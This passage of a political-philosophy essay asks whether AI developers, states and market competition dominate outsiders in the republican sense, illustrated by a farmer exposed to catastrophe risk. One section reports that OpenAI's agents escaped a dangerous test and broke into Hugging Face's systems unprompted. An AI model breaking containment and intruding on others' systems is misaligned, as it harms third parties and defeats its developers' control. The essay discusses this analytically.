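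The disagreement is mainly about how likely someone is to decide to interfere, but with AI there is a second probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer will choose a risky training run, and the run would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and Carter's approach would presumably use that figure. Pettit would ignore the 10%, because it describes only the developer's inclinations, but he couldn't ignore the 1%, because it describes what the developer is able to do to people. In the general's case the second probability is close to 100%, since the missiles work.

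So the example of the general doesn't show that a tiny risk of accident amounts to domination. Pettit says people may not need protection against interference that carries only trivial penalties, and a one-in-a-billion chance of death is probably trivial in this sense, though a 1% chance of killing everyone plainly isn't. Nobody knows where between those figures the risk from a real training run falls, and the developers' own estimates are fairly weak evidence either way.

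Drivers also expose pedestrians to a risk of death, but this argument doesn't make every driver a dominator, because other people decide how fast a driver may go, whether he is fit to drive and what he must pay if he hurts someone. He has some discretion within those limits, and the pedestrian usually has a say in setting them. A developer that sets its own safety standards is more like a driver who sets his own speed limit, though he may well choose a sensible one.

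### Why good intentions don't help

On Pettit's view, the sensible driver is still a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an internal restraint reduces domination only if it disables a person, as a deep-seated neurosis might. Ordinary good will doesn't count, because a person can lose it or set it aside. If it did count, the kindly slaveholder's slaves would be free, and republicans would have to give up their main example.

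The history of Anthropic's promise to pause fits this argument. Outsiders had no say when the company made the promise or when it removed the unconditional version, though it may have had good reasons both times. When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work in 2026, they may have made outsiders safer. But each company decided for itself when to begin and what would count as ready to resume, so the farmer depended on their judgment as much during the pauses as before.

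Publishing the reasons for a decision does little to change this. Maas imagines a dictator who explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They understand him better, but he is still under no pressure to serve their interests. A safety framework that explains a company's thinking in detail may leave outsiders in a similar position. Maas thinks they need "participation teeth", meaning laws that let people force developers to take their views into account.

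Some philosophers think republicans underrate character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Melvin Rogers, who reads nineteenth-century black American republicans as demanding that white Americans change their attitudes as well as their laws. He thinks legal penalties were necessary but could not repair the denial of black people's worth. Feminist critics add that a loving carer could easily hurt the person she looks after, yet it seems perverse to say that she therefore dominates him. These are good reasons to care about developers' character, and the farmer is better off if the people who run AI companies are conscientious and regard her life as important. But carers answer to relatives, neighbours and courts. People do worry about carers who don't, and it would be strange to worry less about a company in the same position.

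A developer would do better to point to pressure from other people. Pettit doesn't require every check to be a law. Social norms, or the prospect of losing others' esteem, can sometimes be enough to stop the powerful from using their power. AI researchers can resign, newspapers can embarrass a company and customers can leave, so a company that took great risks might suffer for it. Competition might be another check, or it might make things worse. Because these pressures are external, they can reduce domination in a way that good will cannot. But they would have to be strong enough to rely on, and most of them are in the hands of employees and customers, who may want faster progress more than the farmer does.

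A company that wanted to stop dominating outsiders could go further and give someone else the power to stop it. It would still matter whether the company could take that power back.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack is a useful test because the harm was real and the company behind the agents was easy to identify. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms can't be dominating agents because they have no wills or intentions. If that is true of these agents, the only possible dominator is the company that built them and was supposed to contain them.

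The breach is good evidence that OpenAI has the capacity to interfere with others. If its agents could break into another company's systems without being told to, OpenAI could presumably have told them to. OpenAI has known what its agents can do since July at the latest, so it now also meets Pettit's awareness condition.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have wanted the attack, so the case doesn't settle whether accidents count as interference. It deliberately ran a dangerous test behind barriers that turned out to be too weak. If knowingly imposing a risk is interference, it matters how likely OpenAI thought an escape was. On a stricter view, the breach was an accident, and OpenAI's responsibility for it doesn't amount to domination.

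Hugging Face is also a poor substitute for the farmer, since it is an AI company with its own engineers and a good chance of making itself heard. The breach is also weak evidence about catastrophe, because an AI that can enter one company's servers may be unable to kill large numbers of people. Predicting a catastrophe from the breach requires further assumptions about how capable later models will be and how well their developers will contain them. Those assumptions may be true, but they are about powers that developers might acquire rather than powers they have now.

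### The United States as a single dominator

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that no single agent controls the race. If one does, the strongest candidate is the United States. The leading developers are American companies, and Congress could require them to get a licence for every large training run, or ban such runs altogether. They race with the government's permission, much as Pettit's worker speaks with her employer's permission. The United States has also restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its rules cover some chips that other countries make with American technology. If it can decide who trains frontier models at home and who gets the hardware abroad, it may seem to control the race.

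Bryan's discussion of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, supports this view. Paul Sagar argued that republicans must regard OPEC as a threat to everyone's freedom because it could suddenly raise prices, a conclusion he thought absurd. Bryan accepts that OPEC has such power, since neither competition nor global regulation effectively constrains it. Control over advanced chips looks similar. An American official can take away a foreign company's or university's option to buy them, and nobody there has a vote.

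The criminal law that deters a developer from attacking a foreign bank may not deter the government that makes the law. The United States could use AI against another country's networks deliberately and probably without punishment, two conditions that no developer's power clearly meets together. American courts, elections and newspapers constrain the government, but they mostly respond to Americans. On Pettit's view, these constraints don't help the farmer, because the people exposed to the power don't control it. On Lovett's view, they might help her if the rules reliably protected foreigners, whoever wrote them.

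The first of three difficulties with calling the United States the single dominator is that power over the racers isn't the same as power over the people they endanger. A government that could ban risky training but doesn't is letting somebody else impose a risk, and it isn't obvious that this counts as interference. Pettit's list of ways to interfere doesn't include failing to stop somebody else. This objection is weaker when the government encourages the race, as President Trump has done.

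China is a bigger problem for the idea that a single developer or state dominates outsiders. Chinese developers answer to their own government, and American export controls can slow them down without giving the US government any say over how carefully they work. Even if China is behind, its developers could still have an accident, and its government could still attack a bank in Nairobi.

Open-weight models pose the last difficulty. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The United States could forbid American companies to publish new open-weight models, and its chip controls make the largest ones harder to run. But once people around the world have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor any government can reliably withdraw the copies or decide what people do with them.

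The five-developer example gives a rough idea of how much control the United States would have. If four of the five developers were American, Washington could stop all four and cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 4.90% to 1%, a far larger reduction than any developer could achieve alone. It couldn't remove the remaining 1%. The real proportions are unknown, and they would change if Chinese developers caught up or sped up in response.

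The United States therefore probably has more power over outsiders than any other agent in the race, and there is a good republican case that it dominates some of them. But it isn't the only agent with such power. Even if the United States became fully answerable to the farmer, she would still be exposed to China and to anyone who could do serious damage with a model that Washington couldn't recall.

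### More than one master

A farmer can have more than one master. A village between two armed bands, either of which could burn it down, is in the power of both. Neither band controls the other or can guarantee that the village will survive, but that is no defence for either of them. If one band left, the villagers would still be in the power of the other.

The bands may also dominate each other. Andreas Schmidt, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that two evenly matched gunslingers dominate each other because whoever draws first can end all the other's choices. Some philosophers deny that this is domination because neither gunslinger is inferior to the other. If Schmidt is right, two states in an AI race might dominate each other while both dominate the farmer. Their power over her would be more objectionable than their power over each other because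 she cannot threaten them.

So it is reasonable to think that outsiders have several separate dominators. The case is strongest for powerful states, which can deliberately use AI against foreigners with little fear of punishment. For a leading developer, the case depends on whether knowingly exposing people to a serious risk counts as interfering with them, and on how much the law constrains the company in practice. The case is weakest for a small developer whose models can't yet do much harm, even if its plans are reckless.

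If this is right, the farmer has a complaint against each of them that doesn't depend on what the others do. In the five-developer example, she can ask each developer to justify the 1% chance of catastrophe it imposes on her, but it is harder to hold anyone responsible for the combined 4.90%.

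## Do the racers dominate outsiders together?

If the five developers in the example were a single agent, the farmer could hold that agent responsible for the whole 4.90%. Republicans accept that people can dominate someone together when none of them could do it alone, as the members of a gang often do. But it is hard to say when several people count as a gang, because almost any set of people could become one.

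### Gangs that might form

Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, turned this difficulty into an objection to republicanism as a whole. Whatever a person wants to do, some group of other people could stop her if they combined. Republicans think that a power dominates even if its holder is very unlikely to use it. If the same is true of coalitions that might form, some possible coalition dominates each person all the time, and nobody has a special complaint. The racers would dominate the farmer together, but so would her neighbours, or the other passengers on her bus.

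Pettit answered that only actual coalitions dominate. Dowding thinks this concedes a good deal, since whether a coalition is actual depends on how people are disposed to behave and what they expect of one another, as well as on their institutions. The concession is awkward for Pettit because he also says that a master's good nature doesn't make his slave any freer.

Christian List and Pettit tried to define an actual coalition more precisely. On their account, a group agent is a set of people organised to form fairly consistent judgments and purposes and to act on them together. A company does this through its hierarchy, and by promoting or dismissing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a class of students, who could drive their professor out of the room if they all chose to. They may all despise him, but a typical class hasn't organised itself to act on it.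 That would change if they had agreed to chase him off campus the next time he set a surprise quiz.

By this standard, each AI company and each state is a group agent, but the racers as a whole are not. No single body decides for all of them how dangerous the next model is, and nobody can dismiss a developer who disagrees. So if group agents were the only collections that could dominate, the racers would not dominate anyone together.

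### The three masters

Simpson (2017) pointed out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that republicans can't easily limit domination to individuals and group agents, because their account of government relies on a looser group. A state strong enough to protect citizens from one another is also strong enough to dominate them. Pettit's solution is that the citizens control the state, ultimately by being ready to resist it. But the citizens aren't a group agent either. They disagree about most things and have no way, outside the state itself, to reach a collective view.

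Simpson concludes that there must be something between a crowd and a group agent, which he calls a team. When holiday-makers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, they may be able to save him by forming a human chain, although none of them could do it alone. If so, they have this power even before they form the chain. But if people who haven't yet joined forces already have the power to rescue someone, or to resist a government, it seems that they also have the power to attack someone.

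He illustrates this with a slave who has three masters, any two of whom could coerce him. If one is eager to do so and the other two refuse, the slave depends on the good will of those two, since either could endanger him by changing his mind. Simpson thinks that the slave is still under their power even if the eager master becomes kind as well. Two masters would then have to change their minds to endanger him, instead of one, but he would still be wise to keep all three happy. Nothing protects him except their kindness, which Pettit has already ruled out as a protection.

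If Simpson is right, republicans must accept either that citizens lack the power to check their government, which then dominates them, or that citizens have this power and could turn it on any individual among them. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free without relying to some extent on other people's civic virtue. If so, the character of the people who run AI companies would matter more to outsiders' freedom than Pettit allows.

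To find out whether a group has the power to invade someone's choices, Simpson imagines that all its members decide to do so together, holds everything else fixed, and asks whether they would succeed. The racers would pass this test easily, but the test seems too permissive, because the customers of most cafés would pass it too.

### What turns a crowd into a team

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that Simpson leaves out what people need to act together. They describe a woman who runs through the same park every evening. Any two people who live along her route could overpower her, but none of them could do it alone. Even if two of them wanted to attack her, they couldn't do it together unless each knew that the other wanted to, each knew that the other knew this, and both could see a way to do it, such as a place to meet. Finding out would be risky, because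 most people would be appalled to be asked. If the two found each other and agreed on a plan, they would be a gang, and nobody denies that gangs can dominate people.

However, a group can dominate someone before its members form any wish to harm him. Lovett and Pettit imagine a black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them told him to get out, the others would back that person up. They dominate him even if they let him finish his coffee. Lovett calls such a group a latent team, meaning agents who have solved, or are about to solve, the problem of acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar case of a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. Any diner who wanted him out could count on the other diners and the staff, whereas a student who charged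 at the lectern couldn't count on anyone.

Lovett and Pettit use this idea to escape Simpson's dilemma. A set of people may be able to act together for one purpose but not another. In a healthy democracy, citizens who would join a protest against an unconstitutional government would not join an attack on a random neighbour, and would probably turn on whoever suggested it.

The slave with three kind masters is a harder case. Lovett and Pettit concede that the masters might reach an understanding so easily that he would have good reason to fear them, but they say he would be fearing a power the masters may soon acquire, not one they already have. The slave might reasonably see little difference, since he has to flatter the same people either way. Still, their reply explains why the customers of an ordinary café don't dominate everyone who comes in. Without some such reply, the complaint against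 the racers would be worthless.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make the test more precise with a simple game. Two agents can frustrate a third person's choice, but only if both contribute. Each loses *c* by contributing and gains *v* if they succeed. If *c* is 1 and *v* is 3, each comes out 2 ahead when both contribute, a sole contributor loses 1, and both get nothing when neither contributes. Each agent will therefore contribute only if they expect the other to. It is stable for both to contribute and also for neither to, and the second outcome would remain stable even if *v* were 300.

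So whether two agents have a joint ability can depend on what they expect of each other, even if their strength and wishes stay the same. Ingham and Lovett call a group a team if its members would succeed in acting together if each cared enough about the result. If they would fail however much they cared, the group is a mere multitude, which can't dominate anyone. The members can be companies as well as people.

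A team may also be harmless because other people constrain it well enough. To judge this, Ingham and Lovett ask whether anyone would behave differently if it became common knowledge that the team had no wish to use its power. In their example, a husband can legally forbid his wife to take a job. Even if she is certain that he never would, employers who aren't certain may not try to recruit her, and she may then see no point in training. Lovett once required the victim herself to take the powerful into account, but this version of republicanism does not. The farmer may never think about AI companies, but if her bank spends money on defences against them that it would otherwise save, then not everyone can ignore their power.

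### Are the racers a latent team?

A group can be a team for one purpose and not for another, so the answer depends on what the racers would be doing together. The table gives a rough judgment of how far they were a team for each purpose in the autumn of 2026.

| Joint action | Would each know that the others wanted it? | Is there an obvious way to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting in outside evaluators | Yes, for at least two American companies | Yes |
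| A long pause by the American companies | Probably, if their public statements are sincere | Not yet |
| A long pause that includes China | Doubtful | No |
| A deliberate attack on outsiders | No | No |

The American companies have many ways of finding out what their rivals want. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Several companies have publicly supported the employees' letter or Amodei's essay, and several signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. If these statements are sincere, the companies want a slower race and know that their rivals do too.

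The matched promises to admit evaluators may not be teamwork, though they look the most like it. Pettit says that each member of a collective agent plays its part if and only if it expects the others to play theirs. Anthropic made its promise without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI seems to have been copying a rival rather than carrying out its half of a plan.

Pettit also distinguishes collectives that work out new plans as circumstances change, such as a town council, from those that have a ready plan for each of a few situations. A team of lifeguards is the second kind, since they know in advance what to do if a current carries a swimmer out to sea. Pettit thinks either kind can dominate people. The conditional promises in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks look something like ready plans. If every racer had made the same promise and trusted the others to keep it, they would resemble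 the lifeguards. But Anthropic promises to match careful rivals, whereas OpenAI may relax its requirements in response to careless ones, and each company judges for itself whether the conditions hold.

There are stronger signs that the racers are a multitude. They keep much of their work secret from one another, so a company can't easily check whether a rival has stopped a training run. The companies that slowed down in 2026 did so separately. The American and Chinese governments have each been suspicious of the other's talk of restraint. Ingham and Lovett point out that laws against collusion leave firms able to restrict output together, but are there to stop them from solving the problem of organising it. Amodei wants a waiver that would let the AI companies solve roughly that problem.

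The employees' letter supports the same conclusion, because a company that can't slow down unless its rivals do, and can't arrange for them to, is a member of a multitude. But in Ingham and Lovett's game, agents who don't care enough about the result also don't contribute. Unless the racers really want a long joint pause, its absence doesn't show that they are unable to organise one. Someone who thinks the companies' calls for coordination are insincere therefore can't also cite the lack of a pause as proof that the companies are unable to coordinate.

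When each company offers the farmer the excuse "We would all stop if we could arrange it", it is in effect denying that the racers are a team. If the excuse is true, it is a good defence against the charge that they dominate her together, but not against her complaint about each company's own 1%. If they could in fact arrange it fairly easily, they have joint power over how much danger she faces and are choosing not to reduce it.

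The world's racers, taken together, are probably not a latent team with power over outsiders. The leading American companies come closer, but mostly on matters where cooperation would protect outsiders. Lovett and Pettit's point about citizens also applies to these companies, which might be able to agree to share safety research without being able to agree to attack a bank.

Some kinds of evidence would change this verdict. Internal messages showing that several companies had agreed on how much risk to accept, or when to release their models, would be strong evidence that they were acting as a team. So would a regular pattern of one company relaxing its precautions and the others following, if all of them had known this would happen. An agreement with common limits, shared inspectors and legal permission would make its members a team even if they had never used it. But if a company broke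 such an agreement as soon as keeping it put it at a disadvantage, that would suggest that the members had remained a multitude all along.

### The remedy that creates a master

To slow down, the racers would need much the same things that would make them a team. Suppose that four of the five developers got permission to coordinate, and used it to cut each member's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.25%. If the fifth carried on as before, the total yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from 4.90% to about 1.99%. The farmer would be much safer, but the four could now jointly control most of the total risk, which nobody could do before. If they thought the fifth developer was catching up, they could agree to go back to 1% each.

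The racers could try to defend themselves as Lovett and Pettit defend the citizens of a democracy, by arguing that the attitudes that hold a safety agreement together might also stop its members from turning on outsiders. This is plausible for a deliberate attack, since a company that proposed one would presumably horrify the rest. It is less convincing for the level of risk. Setting that level is the purpose of the agreement, so members would treat a proposal to raise the limit a little, to keep up with a rival, as ordinary business.

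It isn't obvious that the farmer would suffer more domination overall. A binding agreement would let the four companies check one another, so none of them could raise the risk it creates at will any longer. She might have exchanged four separate masters for one that was more powerful and more careful. Even a republican could admit that she should prefer this, because she would be less likely to be killed.

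So this is a poor argument for letting the race continue, but it bears on the terms of any agreement to slow it. If the members could relax their limits whenever they all wanted to, outsiders would depend on the members' joint good will, as the slave depends on the kindness of his three masters. A reliable law that the companies couldn't change might satisfy Lovett, but it would satisfy Pettit only if outsiders had some control over it. Handing the decision to the American government wouldn't give them that control. Ingham and Lovett say of democratic government in general that popular control moves discretion to someone else without eliminating it, and here it would move to people the farmer can't vote for.

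The racers could avoid the problem by each stopping separately, as the five developers could in the original example, since this requires no joint decision. But then none would have the assurance about its rivals that the companies say they need. The paradox therefore arises mainly for the kind of slowdown the companies have proposed.

### Power without a common plan

Lovett and Pettit think people can dominate someone together only if they are at least ready to act together. Vrousalis disagrees in *The Capitalist Cage*, arguing that capitalists hold collective power over workers even though they share no intentions and never act as a group. The same might be true of the racers.

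Vrousalis's account starts with a man who finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price for helping her out. He dominates her, but this is only a matter between the two of them, and he would have done the same to a man. Now suppose that someone pushes women, and only women, into pits. This third party gives any man who passes by power over the woman he finds there. Vrousalis calls the third party a regulator, and thinks that structural domination always involves a dominator, someone dominated and a regulator who upholds the relation between them. Under capitalism, the dominators are capitalists, the dominated are workers, and the chief regulator is the state, because it enforces the owners' control of workplaces. Vrousalis doesn't think that the structure itself dominates anyone. He thinks that idea confuses what makes domination possible with the people who dominate.

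To show that dominators needn't be a team, Vrousalis imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards. Some of the guards are former prisoners who squeezed through one of the few gaps in the cells. Everyone could live without the prison, but the guards would be worse off, so each has an interest in keeping it going. Vrousalis thinks the guards can dominate the prisoners without being a team if each guard follows his own interest, what is good for the guards as a group is good for each of them, each is able and willing to enforce that common interest, and all of them know these things. A guard can then keep discipline without intending to do it together with the others, even if he expects them to neglect their share.

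A follower of Lovett might answer that these guards sound like a latent team. They know one another's interests, and Vrousalis suggests that they might monitor each other and punish those who don't cooperate. If so, the two accounts are closer than they first appear, since a latent team doesn't need a shared intention either. The regulator is the more distinctive part of Vrousalis's account, because it draws attention to whoever makes the dominators' power possible.

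A regulator in the AI race would have to do more than help the racers by accident. Vrousalis gives the example of a person who trips over a wire and accidentally causes the death of a feminist leader. This may help patriarchy survive, but the person isn't one of its regulators, because tripping isn't a way of upholding it. The governments of the racers' home countries are much better candidates. They enforce the companies' ownership of their models and data centres, decide which training runs need permission, and sometimes urge the companies on. These governments are racers too, but on Vrousalis's account a dominator can also act as a regulator, as a playground bully does when she encourages her friends to bully other children.

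The problem is greater at the international level, where no government above the United States and China upholds their power over Kenya the way a state upholds an employer's power over his workers. Vrousalis also counts norms as regulators, so the belief that falling behind is dangerous might serve as the regulator instead, though a weaker one than a state that can send in the police. Investors and officials who act on that belief would then resemble Gädeke's peripheral agents, whose ordinary conduct sustains someone else's power.

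Vrousalis's argument about class depends on two further features of capitalism that the race may lack. One is that the dominators share an interest, as the guards do. The racers say their interests conflict over the pace of development. If they are right, that conflict sustains the race, whereas the guards' shared interest sustains the prison. The racers may be more like the guards in other respects. Each would plausibly be freer if outsiders could never veto a training run or demand compensation, and each could work to keep things that way without consulting the others. Even here the comparison is imperfect, because some of the companies have asked for regulation and might profit from it.

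The other feature is what Vrousalis calls a double bind. A worker without property needs money to live, so she has to work for some owner. She can do work she wouldn't otherwise choose, such as cooking only for the wage, or she can cook because she values it, but then she needs her employer's permission. The farmer isn't in this position. The racers want nothing from her that she could refuse to give, and she can grow and sell her crops without dealing with them. She is lucky as long as no accident happens, but that doesn't mean anyone has given her permission to farm.

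The argument would fit her much better if she came to need AI to sell her crops or borrow money, and a handful of companies controlled that AI. She could then refuse any one company, but not all of them.

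## Does competition restrain the racers or rule them?

Being able to refuse any one company is valuable. Adam Smith observed that a tradesman lives off a hundred or a thousand customers, so he is somewhat obliged to all of them but not absolutely dependent on any one. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, cites this remark in arguing that republicans should celebrate competitive markets for the same reason they value the rule of law, which is that both stop people from imposing their will on others. If Taylor is right, competition may already be protecting people from the AI companies. But the companies say competition makes them go faster than they would like. Both claims could be true, because the pressure that makes a company treat its customers well may also make it careless about everyone else.

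### What a customer can do and an outsider can't

Pettit made a version of Taylor's argument in his essay "Freedom in the Market". He wrote that in a well-functioning labour market, a worker who suffered arbitrary interference could move to another employer, so nobody would be at the mercy of a particular master. Taylor contrasts this with Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company was once nearly the only employer. A miner there who objected to how his manager treated him had nowhere else to work.

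Taylor then applies Pettit's three-part definition of domination to a perfectly competitive market, in which many buyers and sellers know what is on offer and can switch at no cost. A seller can't interfere at will, because supply and demand fix the price. It can't interfere with impunity either, because its customers leave if it charges more. Taylor concludes that perfect competition extinguishes economic power instead of just spreading it.

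Only a few companies make the most capable AI, so their market is far from perfect, but the mechanism may still work to some extent. Suppose a hospital rents a model, and the company that owns it starts reading patients' records. The hospital will leave if it finds out, if another company sells a model about as good, and if switching is easy. The company can foresee this, so it has a reason to behave well whatever its character.

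This doesn't help the farmer in Kenya much. She probably can't find out how carefully a company trains its models, and no rival can sell her protection from that company's accidents. Above all, she can't take her money elsewhere, because she has never paid the company anything. Taylor doesn't claim otherwise, since he defines market freedom as the absence of domination in economic exchange, and she isn't exchanging anything with the racers.

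The hospital isn't much safer from a catastrophe than the farmer is. If it switches from a reckless company to a careful one, the reckless company's next accident can still shut down the hospital's computers. Switching takes a little revenue from the reckless company, which the farmer can't do, but one hospital's revenue is unlikely to change how a company trains its models. Competition protects customers in what they buy, but it protects most of them from catastrophes little better than it protects outsiders.

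Competition can even make outsiders worse off. Suppose a company took precautions as costly as OpenAI's new monitoring, mainly to protect people who weren't its customers, and raised its prices to cover the cost. To a customer, the increase would look like any other overcharge, and she could avoid it by switching to a rival. Customers' freedom to leave stops a company from charging too much, but it also makes it hard for the company to charge for other people's safety.

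Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and one common remedy is the law of damages. An essay on the market at openDemocracy describes the Learned Hand rule, under which a producer should take a precaution if it costs less than the damage it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that damage. If a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage, the expected damage is $20 million and the company should pay for the precaution. A court that held every developer to this rule would remove much of the advantage of carelessness. But the farmer's protection would then come from the court, not from competition between the companies. The threat of damages is also a poor deterrent when a catastrophe would cost far more than the company owns.

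### Rivals instead of a monopoly

Rivalry does give outsiders a choice of developer. Taylor discusses Richard Dagger's example of a person whose apples are the only food available, so that everyone depends on him. If one company had the only powerful AI, and people came to need it for farming, medicine or defence, it would have a similar hold over nearly everyone. A government might have to ask the company for help defending government networks against the company's own model. If there were several developers, the government could ask a different one.

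Republicans should give this benefit a lot of weight, but it may come with more risk for outsiders. In the example with invented figures, a lone developer would expose the farmer to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and five developers would expose her to 4.90%. She might reasonably prefer the five, since an unaccountable monopolist could raise its 1% at will and interfere with her in many other ways. She might also reasonably prefer the lone developer, because she would be less likely to die. A theory of domination probably can't settle this choice for her, because it doesn't cover how much safety is worth giving up for freedom.

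Whether competition restrains the racers also depends on whether someone can win it outright. The competition Taylor has in mind never ends, and a shop that gains customers this week can lose them next week. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the contest ends when one team wins. If the real race is like that, rivalry prevents a monopoly only until somebody wins, and each company's effort not to lose brings that day closer. Amodei claims that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This suggests that they have competed more like shops so far, but it doesn't show that this will last.

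Taylor reports Pettit's view that setting one private power against another may reduce domination but will never eliminate it, because neither side has to respect the interests and ideas of the people affected. A strong union and a strong employer at least represent two groups with a stake in the result, whereas two AI companies can keep each other from becoming a monopoly without either representing the farmer.

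### Doing what the market rewards

The opposite case is that competition takes decisions out of the competitors' hands. The political theorist William Clare Roberts develops it in *Marx's Inferno*, where he reads Marx as a republican who saw the capitalist economy as a system of domination. Roberts told Polychroniou, in *Dismantling Domination*, that other radicals of Marx's time saw the capitalist simply as a monopolist, with the government as his enforcer. Marx thought they had missed how much capitalists themselves depend on the market. Capitalists, Roberts said, "must act as they do or be replaced by other, more effective capitalists".

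A mill owner may think ten hours is a decent working day while his rivals make their workers stay for twelve. His cloth costs more to make, so buyers go elsewhere, and eventually he has to sell the mill to someone with fewer scruples. If he sees this coming, he may change to twelve hours while still believing it is wrong. His opinion then has no effect on how long anyone works. This is the mechanism Taylor admires. When customers can easily leave, an owner loses the power to overcharge them, but he may also lose the power to be kind to others at their expense.

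An AI company that says it would slow down if its rivals did describes itself as something like this mill owner. It has a view about the right pace, but that view doesn't determine how fast it moves. Critics who see Amodei's proposals as an attempt to form a cartel are closer to the radicals Marx disagreed with.

On this account, the market rules first of all the people who compete in it. Kandiyali (2022), in *Should socialists be republicans?*, quotes Roberts as saying that capitalists are "as subject to impersonal domination as are the labouring classes". This is hard to believe of the founders of AI companies. A founder who leaves the race will probably still be rich, whereas a worker with no savings who leaves the labour market may go hungry. If being able to leave easily frees a worker from her employer, as Taylor thinks, it ought to free a founder from the market too. The company is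 less free to leave than its founder, since it may not survive without investors who expect it to stay at the frontier.

States fit the account less well. A country whose AI falls behind may lose influence and have reason to be afraid, but a more effective country doesn't simply replace it the way one mill replaces another.

Roberts says that in a market everyone's livelihood depends on the unpredictable and uncontrollable decisions of many others. The farmer is already in this position when she sells maize, but because of the grain market, not the AI market. To extend the argument from the racers to her, three conditions would have to hold. The decisions of AI customers and investors would have to determine how much danger she was in, the companies would have to be unable to depart from what those people rewarded, and she would have to lack control over those people. She plainly lacks that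 control. The second condition is the doubtful one, because it is unclear how far the companies can depart from what the market rewards.

Another difficulty is that the customers aren't deciding anything about the farmer, and only want help with their code or homework. Schmidt reports Pettit's view that someone isn't dominated when her freedom depends on several other people's preferences about unrelated matters. If so, the demand for better chatbots couldn't dominate the farmer even if it led to her death. Schmidt somewhat doubts that this distinction always tracks domination. His doubt seems reasonable, since people can have someone at their mercy without having thought about her. But without some such distinction, every shopper would help to dominate everyone whom a change in prices might ruin.

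### Whether a market can have a will

Roberts agrees with other republicans that domination means being subject to somebody's will. He thinks that without a will, talk of domination would be only a metaphor. He argues that market demands meet this condition because they come from the decisions of real people, even though nobody can identify them. Kandiyali replies that these buyers and sellers are anonymous and scattered, so they have no unified will that anyone could be subject to.

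Kandiyali also argues that markets limit arbitrary power instead of exercising it. An owner who chooses workers or locations on a whim will probably lose out to one who doesn't. He thinks the real complaint against the market is that people don't govern themselves when impersonal forces decide what they make and how. He imagines a society in which a lottery makes the economic decisions. Nobody there would live under another person's will, so republicans would have to call its people free, but they wouldn't govern themselves.

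Kandiyali seems to be right that a market as a whole isn't a master in Pettit's sense. But his lottery also suggests that this matters less to the farmer than one might expect. Suppose a monthly lottery set the speed of every AI company. The farmer's danger might be exactly what it is now, and she would have no more control over it. A republican could truthfully tell her that no one was dominating her through the lottery, but that might not reassure her.

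### Pressure and compulsion

Roberts's account also seems to overstate how tightly the market controls AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, and neither lost its place to a more effective company. This is evidence that competition put pressure on them but didn't force their decisions. However, being able to refuse doesn't show that someone isn't being forced. Kandiyali gives the example of a person who can go through either of two doors until someone threatens to take all his possessions if he uses one of them. He can still use that door, but it is no longer a reasonable choice.

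So it matters how much a company would lose by slowing down. Slowing down for six weeks was evidently bearable, but a pause that ended a company's place at the frontier, or its existence, could be an option that no company would reasonably choose.

It also matters what the company does to other people to avoid that cost. Suppose a baker will go bankrupt unless he uses a cheap flour that has one chance in a hundred of poisoning the whole town. His rivals already use it, and if he closes, one of them will take over his shop. The pressure on him is real, but most people would still tell him to go bankrupt. If he used the flour, they might sympathise, and they might think the town should have banned it, but they would still say the decision was his rather than the market's.

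Taylor's and Roberts's arguments both work best in a market with so many sellers that customers quickly punish any seller that acts differently from the others. With only a handful of companies at the frontier, the punishment is probably slower and less certain. Each company therefore has some freedom to treat outsiders better or worse than its rivals do, and to that extent it can't blame the market for what it does.

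### When competition turns power against people

Arnold argues in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* that employers would dominate their workers even if competition left employers no choice in how they acted. He calls power arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people subject to it. His university library's power to fine him isn't arbitrary, because the library has to follow public rules that benefit its borrowers, and he can complain to someone if it doesn't. Competition forces an employer to use its power for profit, which often requires lower wages or faster work. An employer that has to act against its workers' interests is not forced to track those interests, so its power over them is arbitrary, partly because of competition.

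Arnold doesn't think a choice of employers solves this. If one employer harasses his staff and another doesn't, a worker can move, so competition gets rid of some abuses. But she can't escape a demand that every employer makes. AI customers are in a similar position. The hospital can leave a company that reads its patients' records, but if every leading company is racing, it can't rent a leading model from one that isn't.

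Much of Arnold's argument depends on workers' need for wages, and the farmer needs nothing from an AI company. However, he defines the power to interfere more broadly, as the ability to produce consequences that matter to someone else, which includes exposing her to danger. His claim that the two sides' interests conflict also fits her case badly, because the executives don't want a catastrophe either. But the argument requires only that nothing forces the company to take her interests into account, and competition for customers who care about other things doesn't force it to.

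The weak point is Arnold's definition. Taylor notes that Pettit has used two tests of arbitrary power: whether its holder can interfere at will, and whether the interference has to track the interests and ideas of the person who suffers it. A slaveholder's power is arbitrary on both. But the tests give different results for a prison guard who must whip whichever prisoner's number comes up in a daily draw, and whom the governor will shoot if he refuses. The guard can't act at will, but nothing makes him consider the prisoners' interests. Arnold's definition relies on the second test and so makes him a dominator, which seems harsh. On the first test he is only an instrument, and the prisoners should complain about the governor who set up the draw. If there were no governor, as may be true of a market, the first test would imply that nobody dominates the prisoners, which is also hard to believe.

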